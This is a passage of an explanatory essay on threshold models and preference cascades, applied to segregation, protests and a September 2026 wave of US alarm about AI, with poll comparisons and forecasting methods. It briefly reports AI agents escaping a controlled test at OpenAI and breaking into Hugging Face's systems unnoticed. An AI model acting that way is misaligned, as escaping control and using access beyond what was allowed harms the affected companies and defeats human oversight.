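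Some populations may have no tipping point. Efferson gives the example of face masks in a pandemic, when wearing one becomes part of some people's identity and refusing becomes part of others'. Thresholds then cluster at two extremes, and a campaign can win over the first group without reaching the second. If the refusers value being different from the wearers, each new wearer may even make them more determined to refuse. Pizziol and Tavoni's *From niches to norms* describes a similar effect in an online experiment around the 2020 US elections, where political labels undermined tipping by making people value the existing norm more and the alternative less.

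### Neighbourhoods in US cities

Everall and colleagues trace the term "tipping point" to a 1957 work by Morton Grodzins on racial segregation in US neighbourhoods, where white residents tended to move out once the share of Black residents passed a certain level. Schelling's later model explained how this could happen even if few white residents wanted complete segregation. Each departure raises the minority share to the next household's threshold, so that household leaves too.

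Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping points in census data from 1970 to 2000. They reasoned that neighbourhoods with minority shares just below and just above a tipping point should be similar in most other ways. If the white population grows much more slowly, or falls, in those just above it, something probably changes at that point. They found such a break in most cities, at minority shares from 5% to 20%. The break came at higher shares in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant racial attitudes, as a threshold model would predict.

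Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used census data from the same three decades and concluded that Schelling's model largely fails. Under the model, mixed neighbourhoods are unstable and nearly all-white ones are stable, so white residents should leave mixed neighbourhoods faster. Easterly instead found more white flight from neighbourhoods that began with a high share of white residents than from mixed ones.

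The two findings can both be true. Imagine a city in which the white share of the population changes as follows over a decade:

| Minority share at the start | Fall in the white share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20 points |
| 11% | 10 points |
| 13% | 15 points |
| 40% | 5 points |

Comparing neighbourhoods on either side of 12% would show a sudden difference of five points, but comparing the whitest neighbourhoods with the most mixed would show that the whitest changed most. The jump at 12% is real, but which side of it a neighbourhood was on would be a poor guide to how much the neighbourhood changed.

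Easterly's result therefore counts mainly against the claim that crossing a tipping point decides a neighbourhood's future, while the break that Card and colleagues found is evidence of a more modest local effect. Neither study observed the thresholds of individual households. Card and colleagues estimated each city's tipping point from changes in some of its neighbourhoods and tested it on others. This guards against mistaking noise for a break, but it doesn't show that the tipping point could have been predicted before anyone moved.

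### How protests build and fade

Protest movements look more like the cascades that threshold models describe. In their 2024 review, Cantoni and colleagues analysed 1.2 million protests in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020, identified by software from news reports. They counted protests as part of a lasting movement if a country had more than twice its usual number of protests, in at least twice the usual number of places, for at least ten days in a row, with one day's exception allowed.

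By this strict definition, only about 4% of protests belonged to lasting movements, and half of those movements lasted 15 days or less. Protests usually began weeks before a movement's peak, then spread quickly to many more cities just before it. Within a week after the peak, the number of cities with protests fell by 40% on average. In some movements, a month after the peak, there were still protests in 20% as many cities.

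The rapid rise is consistent with a threshold process, but Granovetter's basic model does not predict the fall, because a crowd in that model stays at the size where it stops growing. Some other factor, such as arrests, exhaustion or a government concession, has to explain why people go home. Cantoni and colleagues found a steeper fall in the first week in autocracies and weak democracies, which would fit a crackdown. They add that researchers know much less about why protests end than about how they start.

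Part of the pattern may also come from how researchers measure it. If they align many movements by their busiest day and average them, the average will rise before that day and fall after it, even if the number of protests varies randomly. Cantoni and colleagues checked that their movements are unlikely to be the product of chance, but that doesn't remove the effect of aligning them by their peaks. News coverage could also exaggerate the spike, because editors may report a small-town protest during national turmoil that they would ignore in an ordinary week.

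Even a real spike may be a response to shared news rather than a cascade. If a government doubles the price of bread and unions in 50 cities independently call marches for the same Saturday, the number of protesting cities will jump to 50 and drop sharply the next day, although no city waited for others to protest first.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether protests spread along the routes by which people learn about them. Cantoni and colleagues cite a study by Wu and Strömberg, which found that Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, promoted the spread of protests between cities whose users it connected. This is better evidence of influence than a sudden rise in the national total, but it doesn't show how many protests elsewhere a city's residents needed to hear about before they joined in.

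## The public alarm about AI in 2026 as a test case

In September 2026, one researcher's resignation set off a wave of alarm about AI in the United States within two days. The wave looked like a preference cascade, but so can a response to shared news, as with the two groups of ten people. The case for a cascade depends on surveys and dated statements from before and after the resignation.

### From a July march to a September resignation

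Some people were protesting well before September. Demonstrators held a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, as Huo noted in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development.

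That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, reported that the warning drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, replied that AI could indeed kill humanity and put the chance of that within ten years at over 10%. By Wednesday afternoon, members of Congress from both parties were calling for action.

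On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that AI companies slow down their most advanced research. Three days later, Time magazine ran a report by Perrigo (2026) headlined *The AI Tipping Point*. By early October, leaders of other AI companies had also called for a slowdown, and President Trump had rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China.

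### Four explanations and their predictions

At least four explanations could account for the surge. Many people may have hidden their worry until others spoke up, as in Kuran's model. The hack and the warnings may have been new information that changed people's minds. News coverage may have drawn attention to a view that people already held and had no reason to hide. Or the public may have taken its opinion from the leaders of AI companies.

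| Explanation | Concern in anonymous surveys | Guesses about others' concern | Willingness to speak | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concern | High before, little change | Too low before, then more accurate | Rises sharply | People with little to lose, then more cautious people who have seen them speak |
| New information | Rises after the news | Rise along with concern | Rises among people who changed their minds | Whoever hears the news first |
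| Media attention | High before, little change | Rise, perhaps too far | About the same, but the subject comes up more often | Journalists, then their audience |
| Company leaders | Rises after leaders speak, mostly among people who trust them | Rise after leaders speak | Rises after leaders speak | Leaders, then staff, politicians and the public |

If surveys of people's own views show little change in how worried they were, that would favour hidden concern or media attention as the explanation. A clear rise would favour new information or the influence of company leaders, and the order of events could then help to separate those two. Telling hidden concern from media attention is harder, because it requires knowing what people thought others believed and whether they were afraid to speak.

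### What people told pollsters before and after

Comparing polls is risky when the questions differ. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI and found more negative than positive views in every one, but the percentages depended heavily on the wording. For example, when Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it.

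Even before the alarm, poll results varied with the wording of the question. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 42% of Americans expected AI to affect the country negatively. At the start of April, YouGov (2026) found that 47% felt "concerned" about advances in AI. In late June, 52% told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

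By March, YouGov had found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The 32-point gap doesn't show that fear grew by that much in six months, because someone can think that AI "could potentially threaten" survival without expecting any technology to end the human race.

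Two pollsters asked the same question before and after Coxon's resignation. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) gives results from a question that Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had been asking since March, and Quinnipiac repeated a question from its own March poll. A third comparison uses similar questions from different pollsters. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a Pew finding in June, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll from late September.

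| View | Before 8 September | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | about the same (March) | 53% (published 30 September) |
| AI is advancing or developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% (reported in June) | 64% (24–28 September) |

Only the Reuters/Ipsos question shows a noticeable rise, and that rise could be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is about 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

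Some of the increase may have started earlier. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reported 35% by mid-June, apparently from the same question. A separate poll by Bentley University and Gallup had already found a larger rise by July. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup found that young adults had become especially sceptical, so something was already turning them against AI before Coxon resigned.

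In Pew's yearly surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. None of the three comparisons across September suggests another 14-point rise, so a large part of the public did not turn against AI that month.

The polls are less conclusive about the fear that Coxon raised. A teacher who uses a chatbot to plan lessons might become afraid that AI will kill everyone and still say that it does more good than harm in her daily life. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the closest comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Two readings three years apart can't show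 whether liberals changed their minds gradually or within a week.

YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came after the same series of warnings. Fear of extinction may therefore have grown more than general unease did.

### Whether new information changed minds

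The hack is the event most likely to have given people new information. Many had heard that AI agents might one day escape human control, but this time agents actually got out of a test and into another company's systems. Coxon's warning was less new. VandeHei and Allen point out that Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years, and they attribute the reaction to the tone and timing of Coxon's warning.

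A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that people who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation. This fits the idea that learning about AI makes people more worried, but worried people may read more about AI, so the survey doesn't show which came first. Wider use of AI doesn't seem to have made the public as a whole much more worried. Mitchell reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while Pew's measure of concern rose by only one point.

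Some people did change their minds. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch writer Bregman (2026) recalled laughing at ChatGPT's mistakes in 2024 and thinking young researchers who worked on the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now thinks they predicted better than the sceptics he used to believe. By his own account, he really was sceptical and wasn't hiding concern. But he wrote this in November 2026, when alarm was more respectable, and people don't always remember their old opinions accurately.

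New information could also have changed many minds without affecting the averages much, if it reassured some people and worried others. Polls that question new people each time, as the East German youth surveys did, would miss this.

### Whether company leaders led opinion

Critics of the AI industry often argue that its leaders created the public's fear of AI. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and military AI, while technology executives get very rich.

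The dates rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that Amodei's essay started the surge. Coxon, whom VandeHei and Allen describe as a low-level employee, spoke on Tuesday, Congress reacted on Wednesday, and the essay came out on Saturday. The essay may have sustained the surge, since 69% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos the following week that they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

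Amodei may have been following his own industry's staff. The employees' July letter was called *Pacing the Frontier*, and his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The shared phrase suggests that ideas were spreading from staff to leaders, although people at AI companies may have been using it before either text appeared.

Leaders could still have influenced the public more gradually. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, notes that Amodei had previously put the chance of AI having a catastrophic effect on civilization at 10–25%. People who had heard such figures for years may have found Coxon easier to believe. This influence is much harder to test, because almost any later rise in concern would be consistent with it.

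Public distrust of AI company leaders counts against the idea that their warnings simply persuaded people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, and 24% had some or a lot. But a smoker who distrusts tobacco companies may still take notice if the head of one says that cigarettes kill, because the statement seems to go against the company's interests.

The public also didn't adopt the leaders' particular fear. In a Quinnipiac poll at the end of September, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% more about autonomous AI agents. Before Amodei called for a slowdown, a poll had already found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Many of the 55% were probably agreeing with a proposal that matched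 what they already thought.

The same is true of many politicians' statements. In the spring, Annenberg had found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so the members of Congress who spoke up on 9 September were behind public opinion. Some had also taken a position before, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu, who was renewing his call for an AI "kill switch".

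Senator Ted Cruz had been one of the strongest supporters of beating China in the AI race, but he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. He may have been hiding his concern earlier, or Coxon and the hack may have changed his mind. With elections less than two months away, he may also have been responding to voters.

People may be more influenced by party leaders than by company leaders. Ortutay and Sanders report that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, at a time when a Republican president opposed slowing it down. People may have been taking cues from their own party, but the gap could equally reflect longer-standing differences over regulation or business.

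### What the sceptics add

Sharp attributes the surge to the influence of both leaders and the media. He accuses people in the AI field of amplifying every piece of evidence that seems to confirm their fears and leaving out the qualifications. He thinks this understandably frightens ordinary people, who have been too busy to follow earlier false alarms. One of his examples is GPT-2, a language model that Amodei and others at OpenAI considered too dangerous to release in 2019. He also thinks reports of the Hugging Face hack were too dramatic, because its consequences were very limited.

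Sharp may be right that the danger was exaggerated, but proving the fears right or wrong wouldn't settle which of the four explanations of how the alarm spread is correct. People can hide a mistaken fear for years and then reveal it in a cascade, and they can learn of a real danger from the evening news without any cascade. Sharp calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable", and critics make much the same complaint about the theory of hidden preferences.

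His history of false alarms also makes the timing harder to explain. If leaders had been exaggerating for nearly a decade and the media had been repeating their claims, we would expect the public to have panicked earlier or stopped listening. Something was different in September. The hack may have made the old warnings more believable, or the story of an employee quitting a young company may have been easier to share than another executive's estimate of the risk.

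Commentators disagreed about whether there was too much alarm or too little. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticized Amodei's essay for not going far enough. In December, Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, looked back on "the year of rogue AI that wasn't".

### Fear of speaking, or no reason to speak

The fairly flat polls are consistent with both hidden concern and media attention as explanations for the alarm. In an office of 100 people, for example, 52 might be worried about AI, with five of them mentioning it at work in August and 30 by late September. An anonymous survey would find 52 worried people both times, whether they had been hiding their concern or media attention had prompted them to mention it.

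The other 47 worried people may have kept quiet in August because they thought their colleagues would laugh at them, or they may have had other things to talk about until everyone was reading the same story. To find out, researchers could have asked the staff in August how many of their colleagues were worried, as Bursztyn and colleagues asked the Saudi husbands about support for women working. They could also have asked what each person would say if a colleague raised the subject. If people were hiding their concern, many would have guessed well below 52 and said they would play down their worry.

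The polls described above asked people about their own views, so they can't settle this. But media attention seems the more likely explanation for the general public. Since 2023, about half of Americans had been telling Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and concern was common in both parties. Most people were unlikely to lose a job or a friend by saying that AI worried them. Some may have underestimated how many others agreed, but that alone isn't preference falsification.

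A view can also matter more without becoming more common. In a conversation published by The Argument before the September surge, analysts compared AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion in the US, was unpopular before it happened, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. One analyst worried that it would take a crisis to make AI equally prominent. Media attention would have made existing worry about AI matter more in September if more people had started naming AI among the country's most important problems while the share who were worried stayed the same.

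Staff at AI companies had much more reason to keep quiet, because they could lose their jobs, their reputations or valuable shares. An October survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, seems to show that most of them did keep quiet. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% feared losing equity. The survey found that 72% would support a pause in developing AI capabilities.

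The 82% is less striking than it sounds because the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", although the headline refers to safety. An engineer who kept quiet about a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours would count the same as one who kept quiet about a fear that a chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

Keeping quiet once is also enough for a worker to be counted. Suppose each worker attends 100 meetings a year and has a 1.7% chance of keeping a concern quiet in each one. After a year, about 82% would have kept quiet at least once and about 51% more than once, which is close to what Movchan found. Yet the average worker would have stayed silent in fewer than two of the 100 meetings.

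The result also depends on who answered. "AI workers" might mean researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, or it might include sales staff at any company with an AI product. People who regret staying silent may also be more likely to complete a survey about silence. If a survey reached 1,000 workers and 100 replied, 82 of whom had kept quiet, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. A commercial firm may have less reason to guard against these problems, because a striking result may bring it more publicity.

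Respondents may also misremember how they felt. Movchan published its results about seven weeks after Coxon's resignation, when it had become more respectable to say that one had been worried all along. Lohmann raised a similar objection to interviews with Leipzig residents a year after their marches. An employee who said nothing in a dull meeting in May might later remember being afraid to speak. A survey of the same people in May would have been much better evidence.

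The available earlier surveys show little sign of widespread hidden fear among technical experts. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that existential risk was not their main worry. In YouGov's survey from March or earlier, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, close to the 41% of all Americans.

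Neither result settles the question for staff at the leading AI companies. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as her main worry, because she expects it to do harm sooner. People who have worked in the technology industry include many who repair laptops or sell software and know no more than anyone else about the most advanced models.

It is also unclear what staff at Anthropic would have been hiding. Their chief executive had publicly estimated a substantial risk of catastrophe, so employees had little reason to hide the same fear. They may have had more reason to avoid accusing the company of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity, while Coxon made that accusation and left.

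Hidden concern may therefore still explain some of what happened inside the AI companies, where people may have held back criticism of their employers. Among the general public, it is more likely that media attention made a common view more prominent, on top of a slow rise in concern that had begun before September. New information may have added to that rise, especially in fear of extinction. But the polls rule out a mass change of mind in September, and Amodei's call for a slowdown came too late to have caused the initial surge.

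## What the models can contribute to AI forecasts

Nine years before the alarm of September 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event short of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it socially safe to treat AI as an emergency. AGI means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Yudkowsky uses the ideas of pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge to explain people's calm. The essay ends by warning that people who wait for certainty will probably act too late to help, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted this ending to introduce it.

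### Smoke without an alarm

The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke, someone would have done so in more than 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of students reported it.

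Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only people who look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

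Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is approaching but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what a new achievement means. Some people had thought that beating the world chess champion would require progress towards AGI, but after a computer did it in 1997, chess seemed easier than they had thought. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he and his brother flew two years later.

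Pluralistic ignorance explains why people ignore the smoke, and common knowledge explains why an alarm would make them act. The prediction that no alarm will come depends instead on the history of technology and on how hard it is to tell which advances matter, so it could be right even if nobody is hiding any worry about AI.

The prediction has done fairly well so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on AI safety, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the feats people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has since achieved them without general agreement that AGI was imminent.

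Yudkowsky was less accurate about what a public panic would look like. His essay predicts that any general panic would be a coincidence, set off by a Hollywood film and focused on fairly trivial dangers. The 2026 alarm instead followed a real escape by AI agents and a warning about human extinction. But it didn't produce the agreement that a fire alarm is supposed to create, among either commentators or politicians.

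### Grace's objections

Katja Grace (2021), of the research project AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with its account of alarms. In *Beyond fire alarms*, she argues that even real fire alarms don't reliably get a group to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a safety vest told them what to do, then moved quickly.

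The first film is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lone participant surrounded by calm actors has good reason to think the alarm is false. The film doesn't show what three real participants would do if they all heard the alarm and none had been told to ignore it, which is the case that matters for Yudkowsky's argument.

Grace's larger objection is that people usually respond to danger without a single decisive signal. In a smoky building, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person agrees, a third goes to look, and concern builds. Each person who leaves makes it less embarrassing for the next to follow. She also cites the response to damage to the ozone layer, in which a few worried scientists investigated, a 1976 report supported their concerns, and governments began to ban the chemicals responsible.

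That last step is Granovetter's cascade, and his two crowds help show when each writer would be right. If thresholds run 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, concern can spread from one person to the next without an alarm. But if nobody has a threshold of 1, the first person to worry aloud stays alone, and a public signal that moves several people at once could start the cascade. Whether AI needs a fire alarm therefore depends partly on gaps in the threshold distribution, which neither essay measures.

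In the best reply to Grace's essay, a reader comments that alarms may well be rare, but that this could be why groups respond so badly to danger, as with COVID-19, the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Grace's examples show that concern can build without an alarm, but not that it usually builds in time. She admits that this process is not obviously adequate, and suspects it will be too slow for AI.

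She also doubts that fear of looking frightened is the main cause of inaction. Students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some took it for steam, and two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly. Embarrassment also can't easily explain an earlier experiment, in which people who heard someone having a seizure were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, although nobody could see how they reacted.

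This matters for forecasts because a person who has concluded that there is no fire has no hidden concern to reveal. If AI researchers infer from their colleagues' calm that the risk is low, their silence resembles an informational cascade, and good evidence could end it. If they are worried but embarrassed to say so, better evidence may change little until they know that others share their worry. People's own accounts can't show which explanation is right, because someone who is ashamed of being afraid may not admit it even to themselves.

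### What each use of the models requires

Researchers can explain why a group is currently silent without making a forecast. They have to show that many members are worried, that these members underestimate how many others are, and that they would speak up if they knew the true number. They can measure all of this while the group is still silent.

A warning that opinion could shift suddenly needs different evidence, about how many people have thresholds just above the current level of participation and whether seeing others act would encourage them to join in or lead them to leave it to others. The forecaster doesn't have to name a trigger or a date, but does need to give a probability, because a warning that something "could" happen is consistent with any outcome. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 30 unconnected groups a 20% chance of a sudden shift within a year, about six should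 have one, and there is only about a one in 800 chance that none will.

Forecasting how far opinion will shift is harder. Wiedermann and colleagues propose counting the people who will certainly act, which sets a lower limit, and adding those who might, which sets an upper limit. To narrow that range, forecasters need to know the thresholds of those who might act, and who can see whom.

The timing of the shift is the hardest thing to forecast because it depends on events outside the model. A perfect survey of thresholds in August 2026 would not have helped predict whether Jacob Coxon would resign in September, though it might have shown how many people would follow if someone did. The models are therefore better suited to conditional forecasts ("if ten senior researchers speak out, at least a hundred will follow") than to predicting dates.

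### A forecast with two outcomes

Even someone who knows that a threshold model is correct may have to predict two very different outcomes at once. Take Granovetter's crowd of 100, whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. Participation jumps from about 6% to nearly 100% once the standard deviation passes 12.2. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the standard deviation is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 15. The chance that it is above 12.2 is

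(15 − 12.2) ÷ (15 − 10) = 0.56

The forecast is then a 56% chance that nearly everyone takes part and a 44% chance that only about 1% to 6% do. The average of the possible outcomes is about 57%, but participation in the model does not settle near that level, so a city that planned for it would be wrong by more than 40 percentage points either way.

Small changes in what the forecaster believes make a large difference to the odds:

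| Mean threshold | Range of the standard deviation | Jump occurs at | Chance of near-total participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 to 15 | 12.2 | 56% |
| 25 | 9 to 14 | 12.2 | 36% |
| 25 | 11 to 16 | 12.2 | 76% |
| 24 | 10 to 15 | 11.6 | 68% |
| 26 | 10 to 15 | 12.9 | 42% |

In the last two rows, everyone's threshold has shifted by one point, which might happen after a reassuring speech or a frightening news story. This changes the chance by 20 percentage points. When thresholds are lower on average, a smaller spread is enough to produce the jump.

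Suppose the mean is equally likely to be 24, 25 or 26 by the time of the event. The overall chance of near-total participation is then about 55%, almost the same as before, because the effects of a higher and a lower mean nearly cancel. But the possibility of a shift limits how much better measurement can help. A forecaster who knew that the standard deviation was exactly 12.5 and that the mean would stay at 25 could be certain of a jump. With the mean uncertain as above, the chance is only two in three, because a mean of 26 would prevent the jump.

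These calculations assume that the crowd starts with nobody and that thresholds follow a bell curve. A forecaster would have to allow for errors in both assumptions, and for the chance that some event brings out enough people at once to carry the crowd past its tipping point. These allowances would make the odds even less certain, but giving separate odds for a small and a large response would still be more honest than publishing the average.

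### Predicting public attention to AI

One forecast of public opinion about AI shows how hard it can be to do better than assuming no change. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 421 people took part in a forecasting survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their predictions included the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025.

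Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%. The figure started at about 0.4%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with nearly 1.4 for the median forecast.

The forecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion, so they weren't simply too excited about AI. But they were unusually worried about it. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They may have expected the public to share their worry sooner than it did. Some of those who predicted more than 5% thought that job losses and safety concerns would make attention spike. Epoch AI also suspects that many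 people just picked a round number, and one question in one year can't show that forecasters generally make this mistake.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to forecast again, with public opinion among the topics. The survey closed in January 2026, before the September alarm, so its forecasts will be a useful test of whether anyone anticipated it.

A median also doesn't show whether forecasters expect a gradual rise or a small chance of a sudden jump. Manifold's prediction market based on the 2025 question, *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most important problem before 2026?*, avoided this by dividing the possible answers into ranges. At one point its traders gave a 49% chance to 1% or less, 33% to between 1% and 5%, and 18% to more than 5%. Someone who expected either little public concern or a cascade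 could have bet on only the lowest and highest ranges.

The result also depends on what the poll asks. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* found that 1% of Americans named technology in both August and September 2026, and the share had been no higher in any month since March. Interviews for the September poll began a week before Coxon resigned, so some of the answers came too early to reflect the alarm. But by the end of that month, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about AI when a pollster raises it and still think of prices or immigration first. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities as the midterm elections approached.

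A forecaster who had predicted only "a surge of concern about AI" could cite the 73% as proof, and a critic could cite the 1% against it, so they have to agree on the poll question beforehand. Gallup's question is a poor choice for detecting the start of a cascade, because in a poll of 1,000 people the difference between 0.4% and 0.6% is two respondents.

Repeated survey questions also provide a simple trend to compare the model against. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Assuming no change gives 27% for the following year, and extending the trend in a straight line gives 34%. A threshold model that also predicted 34% could be right without adding anything. It would be useful if it predicted a much larger rise, or none, and was right more often than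 the trend.

### How to test such a forecast

AI companies would be a good place to test the models, because their staff have more reason than the general public to hide what they think. Suppose researchers recruited employees at 40 AI companies and laboratories and surveyed the same people anonymously every month. They would ask:

1. How worried are you about the safety of your employer's work?
2. What percentage of your colleagues do you think are equally worried?
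3. Would you sign a public letter about it if none of your colleagues had signed? If 5% had? If 10%, 20% or 50% had?

The answers to the first two questions would show whether people misjudged one another. The third question uses the strategy method to estimate thresholds. Researchers could also adapt a test from Yudkowsky, who suggests that readers who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else shared their estimate of when AGI would arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, their hesitation wasn't really about AI. Researchers could ask a random half of the staff whether they would act in that imagined situation, and the other half whether they would act as things stand.

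The researchers would record their definition of a sudden shift, and the probability of one at each company, before anyone knew the outcome. They might define it as a rise of at least 20 percentage points within three months in the share of staff who had signed a public letter. Repeating the survey would show how much thresholds had moved since the last forecast.

They could then score the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the shift happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose four of the 40 companies have a sudden shift. Someone who knew only that such shifts happen at about a tenth of companies would give each one a 10% chance and get an average score of 0.09. Suppose the threshold model gives six companies a 50% chance, and three of them shift. It gives the other 34 a 3% chance, and one of them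 shifts. Its average score is about 0.06, so the survey has improved the forecasts.

The model should also have to beat a forecast based only on how worried the staff are. If companies with the most worried staff are the most likely to have a shift, and the questions about colleagues don't improve the prediction, thresholds and hidden preferences have added nothing to the forecast. Forty companies might still be too few to tell, especially if one news story, such as a resignation, affects them all at once, because 40 shifts that followed the same event would be closer to one test than to 40.

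Publishing the answers early could spoil the test, because learning that, say, 60% of their colleagues were worried might lead employees to start the cascade that the researchers were trying to predict. The poll seems to have helped tip the laboratory societies of Andreoni and colleagues in a similar way.

Grace points out that people build fire alarms, and suggests choosing measures of AI risk in advance and agreeing on what to do when they reach a certain level. Researchers could use such an alarm to test why staff had been silent, by publishing the survey results at a random half of the companies and keeping them sealed at the rest. If staff had been silent because they misjudged one another's views, more of them should start speaking up where the results were public. If they had feared for their jobs or thought the risk was low, publication should make much less difference.
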